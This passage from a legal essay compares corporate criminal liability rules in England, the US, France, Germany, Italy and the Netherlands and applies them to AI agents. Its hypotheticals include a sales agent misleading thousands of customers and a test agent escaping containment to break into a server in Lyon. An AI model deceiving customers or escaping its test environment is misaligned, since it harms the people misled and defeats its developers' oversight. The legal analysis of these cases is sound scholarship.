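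In May 2018 Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges against the bank, even assuming the SFO could prove every fact it alleged. The SFO asked the High Court to revive them, and Lord Justice Davis refused in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). The chief executive, John Varley, and his colleagues had wide freedom to negotiate with the investors. But the board and its finance committee had kept the final decision on raising the money, and a credit committee had kept the decision on the loan. The SFO itself alleged that the executives had deceived all three bodies. Davis held that the executives could count as the bank only if they had "entire autonomy to do the deal". Seniority was not enough, and what Varley knew but did not tell the board did not count as the board's knowledge.

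Davis thought the result was both just and legally correct. He found it extraordinary that, on the SFO's argument, the bank would still have been guilty of conspiracy if its finance committee had asked more questions and stopped the deal. Any fine would also have fallen on innocent shareholders. But the bank had received the money, and it would probably have been guilty on the same facts under respondeat superior. *Applications to dismiss*, a blog post by barristers at 6KBW, records that a jury acquitted the last three executives in February 2020, so no court found that there had been a fraud.

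### Safer the less they know

Critics have long argued that the doctrine favours large companies. In a small firm the owner usually takes the decisions and knows the facts, so the directing mind is easy to find. According to comments in Personnel Today's *Move to prosecute over the Hatfield rail crash welcomed*, five companies had ever been convicted of manslaughter, all of them small. The Law Commission warned in 2010 that the rule could make it "impossibly difficult" to convict large companies of some serious crimes (quoted in Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability*, 2022). The Serious Fraud Office speech *Control Liability* gives the example of phone hacking at News Group, where prosecutors announced they could not charge the company because the evidence did not meet the controlling-mind test.

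The Serious Fraud Office's 2018 speech, *Corporate criminal liability, AI and DPAs*, also criticises the rule's incentives. Directors have an "obvious incentive" to distance themselves from operations, because what they do not know cannot make the company guilty. The reasoning holds, although prosecutors have an interest in a wider rule and the SFO had just lost the Barclays case in the Crown Court or was about to. The company is exposed if a director learns of a crime and lets it continue, but not if only people two or more levels below the board know.

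Davis saw "some force" in the point about large firms, but answered that a big company has to delegate and that nobody should presume it does so to avoid prosecution. He also valued the rule's certainty. The SFO, in evidence that the Law Commission summarises, complained that nobody could be sure who was a directing mind. The Barclays litigation supports the SFO, since it took a five-day hearing and a 231-paragraph judgment to establish that a chief executive was not a directing mind. BCL Solicitors, a London firm that specialises in financial crime, defended the rule in its response to the Law Commission. It argued that if a conviction is a moral judgement, it should depend on what the person in control did and intended. That is a good reason not to convict a company over one rogue salesman, but it is less persuasive when the people in control arranged matters so that they would never hear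 about him.

### The warranty firm in an English court

The likely charge against the warranty firm is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The offender must dishonestly make a false statement, intending to gain by it or cause a loss, and must know that it is "or might be" untrue or misleading. The words "might be" make the case against C, the head of sales, stronger than in America, because C had read that the agent "may overstate cover". The prosecutor would still have to prove that C was dishonest and that statements written by software were C's own.

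If the jury convicted C, an American court would convict the firm as well, but under *Tesco* and *Barclays* an English court almost certainly would not. C was not a director, and a head of sales normally reports to a chief executive who can overrule decisions about how to sell. The prosecutor also could not combine A's test results with B's knowledge that human review was off, because the Southall ruling forbids it. *Meridian* would not help either, because Davis saw nothing in the policy of the Fraud Act to justify a special rule in the Barclays case, and the argument for one against the warranty firm is no stronger.

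The result could change if A's results reached the board. A director who read that 3% of test chats contained false statements, and dishonestly kept the agent running for the sake of sales, could make the firm guilty. A director who read the same report and stopped the agent would not face that risk. The doctrine therefore gives directors a reason not to ask for the results, though it does not punish testing itself. If the firm had five staff and an owner who personally ran the tests, switched off the review and launched the agent, the owner's guilt for the same 4,000 misleading chats would be attributed to the firm.

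An AI agent cannot be the directing mind, even if the board gives it complete freedom, because Reid wrote that a company acts through "living persons" and Diplock looked for "natural persons". A human delegate with that much freedom might well be the directing mind. A board therefore runs less risk of a conviction by handing a whole line of business to software than by handing it to a manager.

An offence like the one in *Tesco*, by contrast, requires no guilty mind. If Tesco had put an agent in Clement's place, four steps below the board, to set prices and posters, and the agent had made the same mistake, the offence would be complete and Tesco would have to prove that it had taken precautions. It could not name the agent as "another person", so it would have to show that the error was a mistake, an accident or something else beyond its control. Diplock added that if a company cannot identify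 who was at fault, this shows "a defect in the system" for dividing responsibility among its staff. Such an offence gives a company good reason to put a named person in charge of each agent and to check that the person is doing the job.

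## 1991 to 2024: credit for compliance and the economics of self-policing

American federal courts still convict companies that had forbidden the crime, as in the Portland hotel case. Since 1991, though, a company that took precautions has been able to earn compliance credit, either a lower fine or a prosecutor's decision not to pursue the charge.

### Points off the fine

When Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984, senators worried that offenders could write off small fines as a cost of doing business. Grilli, Maass and Ray recount in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) that the Commission first considered basing companies' fines either on blame or on the harm done and the chance of detection. It settled on a "carrot and stick" scheme, in force since November 1991, which gives companies a financial reason to police themselves.

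A judge applying the scheme starts with a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table of offence levels. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a factor that depends on the company's culpability score.

Every company starts with five points. It gets up to five more, rising with its size, if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it. Similar past offences, breaching a court order or obstructing justice add a few more. An effective compliance programme takes off three points. A company that reports the crime before any investigation, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility has five points taken off, but only two if it cooperates and accepts responsibility without making that report. At ten points or more, the fine is two to four times the base. At zero or below, it is 5% to 20% of the base.

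Suppose an American jury convicted the warranty firm because C, the head of sales, had welcomed the overstated cover. Because the firm has 900 staff, C's seniority would add three points to its score, bringing it to eight. The fine would then be 1.6 to 3.2 times the base, or £1.92 million to £3.84 million if the base were the firm's £1.2 million gain. If the firm had promptly reported the fraud, cooperated and pleaded guilty, the range would be £720,000 to £1.44 million. Either way, the firm would normally also have to repay its customers.

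C's involvement would ordinarily rule out credit for a compliance programme. Since 2010, a company in that position can still receive credit if its compliance staff report directly to the board, its programme found the crime before outsiders did, and it reported the crime promptly. A programme counts as effective only if the company has procedures to prevent and detect crime, trains both senior and junior people, and regularly assesses where crimes are likely. Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, count only two comprehensive revisions of the scheme in its first 26 years.

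The rules on fines do not cover environmental crimes or most food and drug offences. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, judges applied the rules to about a third of the organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025.

### Sparing the company a charge

Prosecutors can offer a company a way to avoid conviction, which it would rather have than a discount on the fine. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. The Justice Department later added this instruction to its manual for prosecutors.

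Prosecutors who do not want a conviction have three main options. They can decline the case. They can sign a non-prosecution agreement, under which they file no charge while the company keeps its promises. Or they can sign a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), under which they file a charge and suspend it while the company pays, reforms and reports on its progress. If the company breaks either agreement, they can prosecute.

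A few companies a year settle or face charges in this way. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*, the department's main fraud unit took action against 15 companies in 2025, for a total of nearly $1 billion. Three of those actions were indictments. The unit was also overseeing the compliance programmes of 39 companies under earlier deals, six of them through independent monitors.

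The consumer group Public Citizen objects that these agreements mostly go to large companies, and that 15% of the agreements with large companies involve repeat offenders. Of the companies that federal courts sentenced in fiscal 2024, 72% had fewer than 50 employees. Favouritism may not explain all of this difference. Thomas's explanation that guilt is easier to trace in small firms may also apply, and small firms can rarely afford an elaborate compliance programme.

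Companies now get the most credit for disclosing their own misconduct. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the Justice Department's policy of March 10, 2026, the first to cover all its criminal work except antitrust. It replaced the separate policies of individual units and U.S. attorneys' offices, but Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) finds it largely consistent with the Criminal Division's previous policy. Under that earlier policy, prosecutors declined to charge a company that voluntarily disclosed misconduct, cooperated fully and promptly remedied the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. The department reported five such declinations in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*.

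A company that cooperates and reforms may narrowly miss the conditions, for example because it reported too late for the report to count as voluntary. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* says such a company can still expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and 50% to 75% off the penalty. The policy does not protect individuals, so C could still go to prison even if the warranty firm reported the fraud and avoided a charge.

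### The Justice Department's questions about AI

Prosecutors judge a company's precautions using the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), first issued in 2017. They ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and gives it enough resources, and whether it works in practice.

The September 2024 update added questions about AI. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, prosecutors should ask how the company assesses AI's potential impact on its ability to comply with criminal laws, and whether it has a process for managing the risks of new technologies. They should also ask what controls keep an AI system to its intended purpose, what human decision-making the company judges it against, and how quickly the company can detect and correct bad decisions.

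The warranty firm would have poor answers to these questions, because it launched its agent despite A's test results and with human review switched off. But prosecutors normally reach these questions only when they have a crime to charge. If the agent's false statements did not amount to a crime by anyone, prosecutors would have no charge to drop or fine to reduce, so even the best answers would not help the firm.

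### Why a company may prefer not to look

Credit also addresses a less obvious problem, which Arlen identified in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that must pay for every employee crime that comes to light, whatever precautions it took, may be better off not looking for crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) developed this point into a general theory of how to design corporate liability.

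They observe that people commit the crimes but often cannot pay for the harm, and they share Browning's view that a company that has to pay will try to control its staff. Some controls, such as better security at a warehouse full of painkillers or pay that does not depend on short-term sales, make crime harder or less rewarding. An unconditional fine is a good way to encourage these controls, because each crime prevented saves the company money.

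Monitoring, investigating and reporting deter some crimes, but they also expose the crimes that still happen, and the company has to pay for those.

Suppose a company's employees will commit ten offences if nobody monitors them. The authorities will detect 10% of these and fine the company 100 for each one detected, so it expects to pay 100. Monitoring costs 20, reduces the offences to six and raises the detection rate to 30%. The company then expects to pay 180 in fines for 1.8 detected offences, or 200 including the cost of monitoring. It therefore does not monitor, although monitoring would prevent four offences.

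A higher fine makes matters worse. If the fine doubles to 200, the company expects to pay 200 without monitoring and 380 with it.

Credit can reverse the result. If the company gets 70% off each fine for having monitored and reported, its expected fines fall from 180 to 54, and its total cost with monitoring is 74. That is less than the 100 it would expect to pay without monitoring, so the company monitors. In this example, the discount must exceed about 56% to have this effect. At 50%, the total cost with monitoring would be 110, and the company would still choose not to monitor.

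Arlen and Kraakman calculated that under the 1991 scheme a large company might cut its fine by only 50% by reporting a crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility. A company that has already discovered a crime has to weigh the certainty of a reduced fine against the risk of a full one. With a 50% reduction, reporting saves it money only if the authorities have more than a 50% chance of finding out anyway. With a 70% reduction, that threshold falls to 30%. If employees can see that the company would lose money by reporting them, its threats to report them will not deter them.

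### Paying for the harm that remains

A complete defence for companies that monitor would encourage monitoring more strongly than a discount would, but monitoring does not stop every offence, and the company would pay nothing for the rest. If each offence in the example causes 30 of harm to other people, the six remaining offences cause 180. Suppose also that the line of business earns 150 before fines and monitoring costs.

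| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | The company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100, no credit | 100 | 200 | Continue without monitoring |
| Fine of 100, 70% off for monitoring and reporting | 100 | 74 | Continue with monitoring |
| Fine of 100, full defence for monitoring | 100 | 20 | Continue with monitoring |
| Fine of 300, cut to 100 for monitoring and reporting | 300 | 200 | Stop |

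The business earns 150, costs 20 to monitor and does 180 of harm, so it leaves society as a whole 50 worse off. Under the full defence, the company still makes a profit of 130 and can continue the business. The 70% discount also lets it continue.

The last row follows Arlen and Kraakman's solution. A company that polices itself well should still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, here 30 divided by 30%, or 100. A company that does not should pay 30 divided by 10%, or 300. The company then prefers to monitor, but its costs exceed what the business earns, so it must find a safer way to operate or close the business. The discount is two-thirds, close to the second row's, but it applies to a much higher fine.

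Arlen and Kraakman also thought the Sentencing Guidelines set fines too low for the remaining harm when a company earned full credit. The fine would be at most 80% of the victims' loss, and for some companies 20% or less, even though many of their crimes would never be detected. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen opposed a compliance defence but supported deferred and non-prosecution agreements. The UK, by contrast, gave companies a full compliance defence to its failure-to-prevent offences.

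The remaining harm matters particularly for AI agents because a company can expand their use at little cost. If the warranty firm reduced the rate of false statements from 3% to 0.3% but held ten times as many chats, it would still mislead 4,000 customers. A full defence based on the quality of its checks would give the firm no reason to care how many chats it held.

### An agent that records everything

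Arlen and Kraakman's main example of monitoring is a brokerage firm that tapes its brokers' calls. The tapes discourage fraud, but prosecutors can subpoena them, and a company has no right to withhold records on the grounds that they incriminate it. In one case, investigators used a trading firm's own records and taped calls against it.

The operator of an AI agent can cheaply store the messages the agent receives and sends and the commands it runs, and can search them with software. These logs are much more complete than the evidence an employer normally has about its staff, and prosecutors can use them too.

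In the earlier example, suppose that searching the logs costs only 2 but exposes 80% of the offences. If six offences still happen, the expected fines are 480. Even with a 70% discount, the company pays 144 in fines and 2 for monitoring, compared with 100 if it does not monitor. The discount would have to be about 80% for monitoring to save the company money. Better detection therefore calls for a larger discount, and a discount that is large enough for human employees may be too small for agents.

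That calculation assumes that monitoring prevents no more offences than it did among human employees, which may be too pessimistic. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so a log does not deter it as a tape deters a broker. But the company can change an agent's instructions or block a type of action in every copy at once. If monitoring cut the offences from ten to one, the expected fines would be 80 and the total cost 82, so monitoring would pay even without credit. The warranty firm could probably come close to this, since software could check each statement about cover against the policy's terms before the customer saw it. Mistakes would be harder to correct in an agent with a vaguer goal and a wider choice of actions.

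The result also depends on whether the logs would exist without monitoring. Many companies keep them to fix faults, and the agent's developer may hold copies. If prosecutors can search the same logs and find 80% of the offences whether or not the company has read them, ignorance no longer lowers the company's expected fines. It would face 800 for ten offences without monitoring and 482 for six with it, so even an unconditional fine would lead it to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman likewise thought unconditional liability sufficient where the government can easily detect misconduct. A legal duty to keep agents' logs could therefore partly substitute for compliance credit, provided that investigators have reason to ask for them. Complaints from misled customers may give them one, but the owner of a hacked computer may not know whose agent broke in.

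These calculations assume that a company pays when its agent causes harm. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongs by employees, and extended their conclusions to unintended harm only where liability for it is strict. American fraud and hacking laws do not impose strict liability, and an AI agent is not an employee under respondeat superior. A company that never reads its agent's logs may therefore face an expected criminal fine close to zero, which would make a 70% reduction worth almost nothing. Reading the logs costs money and could give an employee the knowledge that makes the company guilty if the agent keeps running. Civil liability gives the company some reason to read them, but compliance credit gives it almost none unless the criminal law makes it liable for what the agent does.

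By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had also tried to encourage companies to look for violations by letting them withhold their environmental audits from courts and prosecutors. Arlen and Kraakman objected that this privilege also protects the guilty employees whom an audit reveals. The objection is weaker for tests of an AI agent, which may reveal no guilty employee. But a privilege covering A's test results would hide the clearest proof that someone at the warranty firm knew about the false statements.

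### Evidence on credit and deterrence

Judges have almost never given credit for a compliance programme. Grilli and colleagues found that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 earned it. About half of the organisations fell outside the fine rules and could not have earned it, but the rate among the remaining 2,421 was still about one in 220. None of the 11 had reported its own crime. In fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, one of the 36 organisations sentenced under the fine rules had an effective programme, and none had reported its offence.

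The rarity of credit does not show whether compliance programmes work, because sentencing figures cover only convicted organisations. A company whose programme prevents crime never reaches a sentencing hearing, and one whose programme finds a crime may report it and escape a charge. Grilli and colleagues note that 89.6% of the convicted organisations had no programme, and suggest that this may have contributed to their prosecution. But 70% had fewer than 50 employees, and many law-abiding firms of that size probably have no programme either. In fiscal 2021, 58% of the convicted organisations reported having a programme. To measure the effect of programmes, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without them, including companies that were never convicted.

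There is more research on whether the law deters corporate crime at all, though it is not very encouraging. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments and regulators' actions. The studies ranged from experiments asking managers how they would act in a hypothetical situation to comparisons of companies' actual records. The researchers grouped them by type of intervention, by whether they examined individuals, companies or places, and by whether they tracked their subjects over time. Of the 40 possible combinations, 19 had enough data to calculate an average effect.

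Most of the average effects were decreases in crime, but they were too uncertain to rule out chance, and a few were increases. New laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies, but only in studies that compared companies at a single point in time, which cannot easily show that the law caused the difference. Punishments tended to deter, but few of the results were statistically significant. Older studies and those with weaker designs found stronger effects, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

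Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only intervention that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, though not in every type of study. Combinations of interventions consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The paper recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other measures.

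Both reviews measured what governments did, so they provide little evidence about companies' own compliance programmes. They are evidence against relying on larger fines alone, and Arlen's argument gives one reason larger fines might disappoint. Evidence on pay bears more directly on companies' internal choices. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies in which some corporate crimes were more common at firms that judged staff mainly on short-run profits. The warranty firm's agent had a similar incentive built into its goal, and the firm could have changed that goal without waiting to see the results in a log.

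## European Union, 1997 to 2026: leading persons, failed supervision and fines

European Union law makes poor supervision one of the grounds for corporate liability, whereas American law makes a company answer for its employees' crimes and treats good supervision as a reason for leniency. The EU adopts directives that set minimum rules, the member states write those rules into national law, and national courts decide the cases. The directives require that a company can be "held liable" and that penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but a state may choose administrative fines instead of convictions, as Germany does. States may also go beyond the minimum. Eurojust, the agency that helps national prosecutors work together, makes this explicit for the newest directive in its *Note on Directive (EU) 2026/1021 on Combatting Corruption* (2026).

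### Leading persons and the people under them

In June 1997 the member states signed a protocol on fraud against the EU budget and related bribery and money laundering. Article 3 contains a clause on company liability that the EU has reused ever since with small changes. A company is liable if a person in a "leading position" commits one of these offences for its benefit, or if a leading person's lack of supervision or control made it possible for a subordinate to do so. Leading persons are those with power to represent the company, authority to take decisions on its behalf, or authority to exercise control within it.

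Any one of these powers is enough, so the clause covers more people than the English directing mind test. John Varley, who could represent Barclays as its chief executive, would almost certainly have been a leading person. Under the supervision rule, a company can be liable for the acts of its most junior staff, as under respondeat superior, but only where supervision was poor. The Portland hotel company, which had forbidden the boycott, could at least have argued that its supervision was adequate.

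Both parts of the clause require a human offender. The supervision rule covers offences by "a person under its authority", and an AI agent is not a person. If a manager neglects to check on a salesman and an AI agent, and both send customers the same lies, the neglect makes the company liable for the salesman's fraud but not for the agent's messages.

### Hacking, pollution and corruption

Article 10 of Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, applies the clause to hacking. The directive's requirement to punish illegal access covers only intentional access. Its preamble rules out criminal liability for people who act without criminal intent, for example because they did not know the access was unauthorised. States must have jurisdiction over attacks on computers in their territory even when the attacker is elsewhere.

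If a foreign developer tests an agent's hacking skills in a closed environment, and the agent gets out and breaks into a server in Lyon, French courts would have jurisdiction. To convict anyone, though, they would need a person who intended the break-in. An engineer who saw it happening and chose to let it continue might be guilty, but one who carelessly left a network connection open would not be. Without a guilty engineer, the company would not be liable under Article 10 either.

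The 2017 directive on fraud against the EU's financial interests repeats the clause but protects only public money. No EU criminal directive therefore requires states to make a company liable for deceiving private customers, as the warranty firm's agent did.

The 2024 directive on environmental crime is more useful for harm caused by AI agents, because several of its offences require only serious negligence. If a plant manager lets an agent run the waste valves with the alarms disconnected, and the agent poisons a river, the manager can be guilty of an offence through serious negligence. The company is then liable if the offence was for its benefit and either the manager is a leading person or a leading person failed to supervise the manager. Italy implemented the directive by decree in 2026. *La riforma dei reati ambientali in attuazione della Direttiva (UE) 1203/2024* (Magro Malosso, 2026)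 examines the decree and its changes to company liability.

The same directive introduced much larger fines. For the most serious offences, the maximum for a company must be at least 5% of its worldwide turnover or €40 million, and for others at least 3% or €24 million. The anti-corruption directive follows this pattern. Linklaters' *A raised floor across the EU* reports that the maximum must be at least 5% for bribery and misappropriation and 3% for offences such as obstruction of justice. A state may choose the fixed amount instead of the percentage. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 5% is €1 billion, which is 25 times the fixed amount of €40 million.

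The EU adopted the anti-corruption directive on April 21, 2026, and member states must put most of it into national law by June 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Anti-Corruption Directive*. The directive keeps the two-part liability clause. It makes effective compliance measures a mitigating factor, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Adopts Bloc-Wide Anti-Corruption Directive*. This is closer to the American discount than to the full defence in Britain's failure-to-prevent offences.

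### France: an organ or a representative

Article 121-2 of the French penal code makes a company criminally liable for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. Organs include the board and the chief executive. The courts also treat an employee as a representative if management has formally delegated its powers over some area, such as site safety, to them. In the 2000s the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, sometimes upheld convictions without asking which organ or representative was at fault. Since about 2011 it has generally required the trial court to identify one.

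French law is more flexible about crimes of carelessness. Since 2000, a person who indirectly caused a death has been guilty of involuntary homicide only if the fault was serious or deliberate, but an ordinary fault by a company's representative is enough to make the company guilty. A French court can therefore convict a company when no individual is guilty. On facts like those of the Southall crash, a French prosecutor would have needed to prove only an ordinary lapse by the director responsible for safety, rather than gross negligence by a manager. The lapse could have been neglect of a driver's working conditions or of an AI agent that ran the signals.

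For intentional crimes the exception does not apply, and a court still needs an organ or representative who had the required intent.

### Germany: the duty to supervise

German prosecutors cannot charge a company with a crime, but they can seek a fine under the Regulatory Offences Act. Section 30 allows a fine when a leading person commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. Under section 130, a business owner or manager commits a regulatory offence by intentionally or negligently failing to provide necessary supervision, if someone then commits a violation that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. Section 30 makes the company liable for the manager's offence.

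In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig used these rules to fine Volkswagen €1 billion over diesel cars whose software cheated emissions tests, citing poor supervision in its engine-development department. The fine consisted of €5 million as punishment and €995 million to remove the company's economic gain. The law then generally capped the punitive part at €10 million for intentional offences and €5 million for negligent ones, well below the fines in the newer directives. Judges can reduce a fine for a good compliance system, and in 2017 the Federal Court of Justice said that improvements made after the offence can also count.

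Prosecutors do not have to identify the careless manager if it is clear that some leading person failed to supervise. But they must show a violation that proper supervision would have prevented. If a duty binds the company and can be breached through negligence, as many reporting duties can, an agent that stops filing reports may expose its supervisors and the company to fines. Fraud and hacking require intent, so section 130 does not apply when an agent lies or breaks into a computer unless a human being intended the result.

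### Italy: the organisational model and the unknown offender

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 calls a company's liability "administrative", but criminal courts decide it, usually in the same trial as the underlying crime. A company is liable only for crimes on a list, which had grown to 25 categories by January 2026, according to *Responsabilità Amministrativa degli Enti* (2026), a circular on the decree. A senior person or a subordinate must have committed the crime in the company's interest or to its advantage.

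In 2007 a fire at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin killed seven workers. The company did not profit from the fire, but in 2014 Italy's highest court held that avoiding the cost of safety measures counts as an advantage to a company.

The decree also offers a complete compliance defence. A company is not liable for a subordinate's crime if it had already adopted and effectively applied an "organisational model", a set of procedures suited to preventing crimes of that kind. If a senior person committed the crime, the company must also prove that an independent internal body monitored the model properly and that the offender fraudulently evaded it. The construction company Impregilo proved this in litigation that ended in 2022. Its chairman and managing director had altered financial figures that staff had prepared for publication. An American court would probably have convicted the company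 on the same facts, whatever its procedures.

Article 8 makes the company liable even if nobody has identified the offender. This deals with cases in which a crime clearly took place but responsibility is spread across departments. A court must still be satisfied that some human being in the company committed a crime.

The decree has had less effect than its text suggests. *Impresa e rischio penale* (Bernasconi, 2026) describes it as in poor health at 25 and examines why it so often goes unapplied. On August 4, 2026, the Italian government approved a bill to revise the decree, according to *Riforma 231, AI Act e riordino Corte conti* (NT+ Diritto, 2026).

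### Italy's new AI offence

Law 132 of September 2025, Italy's general statute on AI, made it a crime to harm someone by spreading deceptive deepfakes without that person's consent. It also required the government to create new offences, intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt safety measures in AI systems. The government's rules for attributing AI-related wrongs to people and companies had to take into account their actual control over the system. Picotti, who analysed the law's criminal provisions, objected that Parliament had not given the government clear criteria for the new offences.

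Italy's government issued Legislative Decree 160 on September 9, 2026, and it came into force on September 30, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports. The decree adds article 437-bis to the penal code. The article punishes people who fail to adopt technical safety measures or human oversight for a high-risk AI system, if the failure endangers life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security.

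Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains the offence using the draft text and the government's announced changes. The offence covers people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use such systems, so it applies to both developers and deployers. Gross negligence is enough for liability but carries a lower sentence. The decree also adds the offence to the Decree 231 list, with a company fine of 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million at the usual value of a unit. A court may also exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies or suspend its licences, but it cannot shut down the whole business.

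Article 437-bis matters because it makes people's omissions the crime, rather than the agent's acts. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank emergency patients, and managers switch off the nurses' review to save money. The agent then sends patients with heart attacks to the back of the queue. The managers may have committed the offence by removing the review, even though nobody intended the result, and the saving is the hospital's advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* stresses that an isolated algorithmic error does not make a company liable, but adds that using an outside supplier does not automatically protect it.

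Rinaldini expects article 8 to matter here because many people inside and outside a company contribute to an AI system, and their roles may be hard to separate. If nobody can establish who switched off the hospital's review, the hospital may still be liable. But a court would have to conclude that an unknown person acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which is difficult without knowing what that person knew. Rinaldini hopes judges will not turn the offence into strict liability in practice, since AI safety standards are still changing quickly.

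The offence also gives companies a better reason to test than rules that depend on what employees knew do. A company that avoids tests so that nobody learns of a danger may have omitted a safety measure. Records of tests and checks are also evidence that a company's organisational model works. The offence covers only systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, policing, education and critical infrastructure. That definition normally excludes sales agents and general-purpose agents that hack a company's server.

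### The Netherlands: reasonable attribution

Under the Dutch penal code, both human beings and companies have been able to commit crimes since 1976. In 2003, in a case about slurry spread on farmland, the Dutch Supreme Court explained when a company commits an offence. A court must be able to reasonably attribute the conduct to the company, and an important guide is whether the conduct took place within the company's "sphere". It may have done so if someone working for the company did it, if it was part of normal business, if it was useful to the business, or if the company could decide whether it occurred and accepted it. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct can count as acceptance.

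An agent's acts fit most of this description, since they are part of the business and useful to it, and the company can stop them. Only the reference to someone working for the company assumes a human being, and a prosecutor need not prove every circumstance, because the court offered them as guides. The judges were thinking of human conduct, so applying the test to software would be a new step, but a much smaller one than in France or Germany.

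A company's intent can come from an individual, but a 2016 judgment confirmed that a court can also infer it from the company's policy or from what happened inside it. Dutch law treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance as intent for many crimes, including computer intrusion. If a developer's records showed that its agents had repeatedly escaped from tests, and it kept running the same tests without better barriers, a Dutch prosecutor could argue that the developer had itself accepted the next break-in. A company that takes reasonable care, however, has a good argument that it did not accept the conduct.

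### The warranty firm on the continent

The four countries would probably treat the warranty firm differently. In Italy the firm would not be liable under Decree 231 even if C, the head of sales, had set out to cheat customers, because the decree's list of crimes covers fraud against public bodies but not ordinary fraud against private customers.

In France, C's conduct would count against the company only if management had delegated its powers over sales to C. Fraud would also be difficult to charge because it normally requires more than a plain lie under French law, so prosecutors would probably prefer to charge a misleading commercial practice.

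The firm would be at greater risk in Germany. In German courts, someone acts intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it. If a court found that C had understood the warning and accepted false statements for the sake of sales, C would be guilty of fraud. As head of sales, C probably holds a leading position, so prosecutors could seek a fine against the firm that also removed its £1.2 million gain. If C sincerely thought the problem was trivial, nobody would have committed fraud, and the switched-off review would not matter under section 130.

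A Dutch prosecutor could attribute the chats to the firm without relying on C. Proving the aim of unlawful gain that Dutch fraud requires would be harder. A's test results, B's knowledge that human review was off and the warning to C would be evidence of what happened inside the firm, but a court might doubt that three employees' separate knowledge amounts to an aim that none of them had.

Consumer law is a more reliable way to hold the firm liable everywhere. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid misleading statements even if no one meant to deceive. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the firm's turnover in those countries. If all of the firm's £200 million turnover came from them, the maximum would be at least £8 million.

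### Fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state and places duties on companies themselves, but it does not create crimes. The maximum administrative fine for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one. The warranty firm's ceilings would be the fixed amounts, because 7% of its turnover is £14 million.

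The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but not that anyone committed a crime.

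It probably does not have to identify a careless employee either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a fine of about €14.5 million against Deutsche Wohnen, a German landlord accused of keeping tenants' data for too long. The court held that under EU data-protection law, a state may not make such a fine depend on tracing the breach to an identified individual. The authority must prove intent or negligence, but the management need not have acted or even known. The AI Act's provision on general-purpose models uses the same words for fault, and the court is unlikely to read them more narrowly.

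The Act is still a poor fit for the warranty firm. Customers must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, but no general duty requires a sales agent to be accurate. The ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a £300 loss on a warranty probably does not qualify.

### Is research exempt?

The Act exempts models and systems that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, and a central issue is likely to be whether these exemptions protect a developer whose agent breaks out of a test.

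The developer can argue that an unreleased model in an evaluation is still in pre-market testing, so the duties to reduce risks and report incidents have not yet begun.

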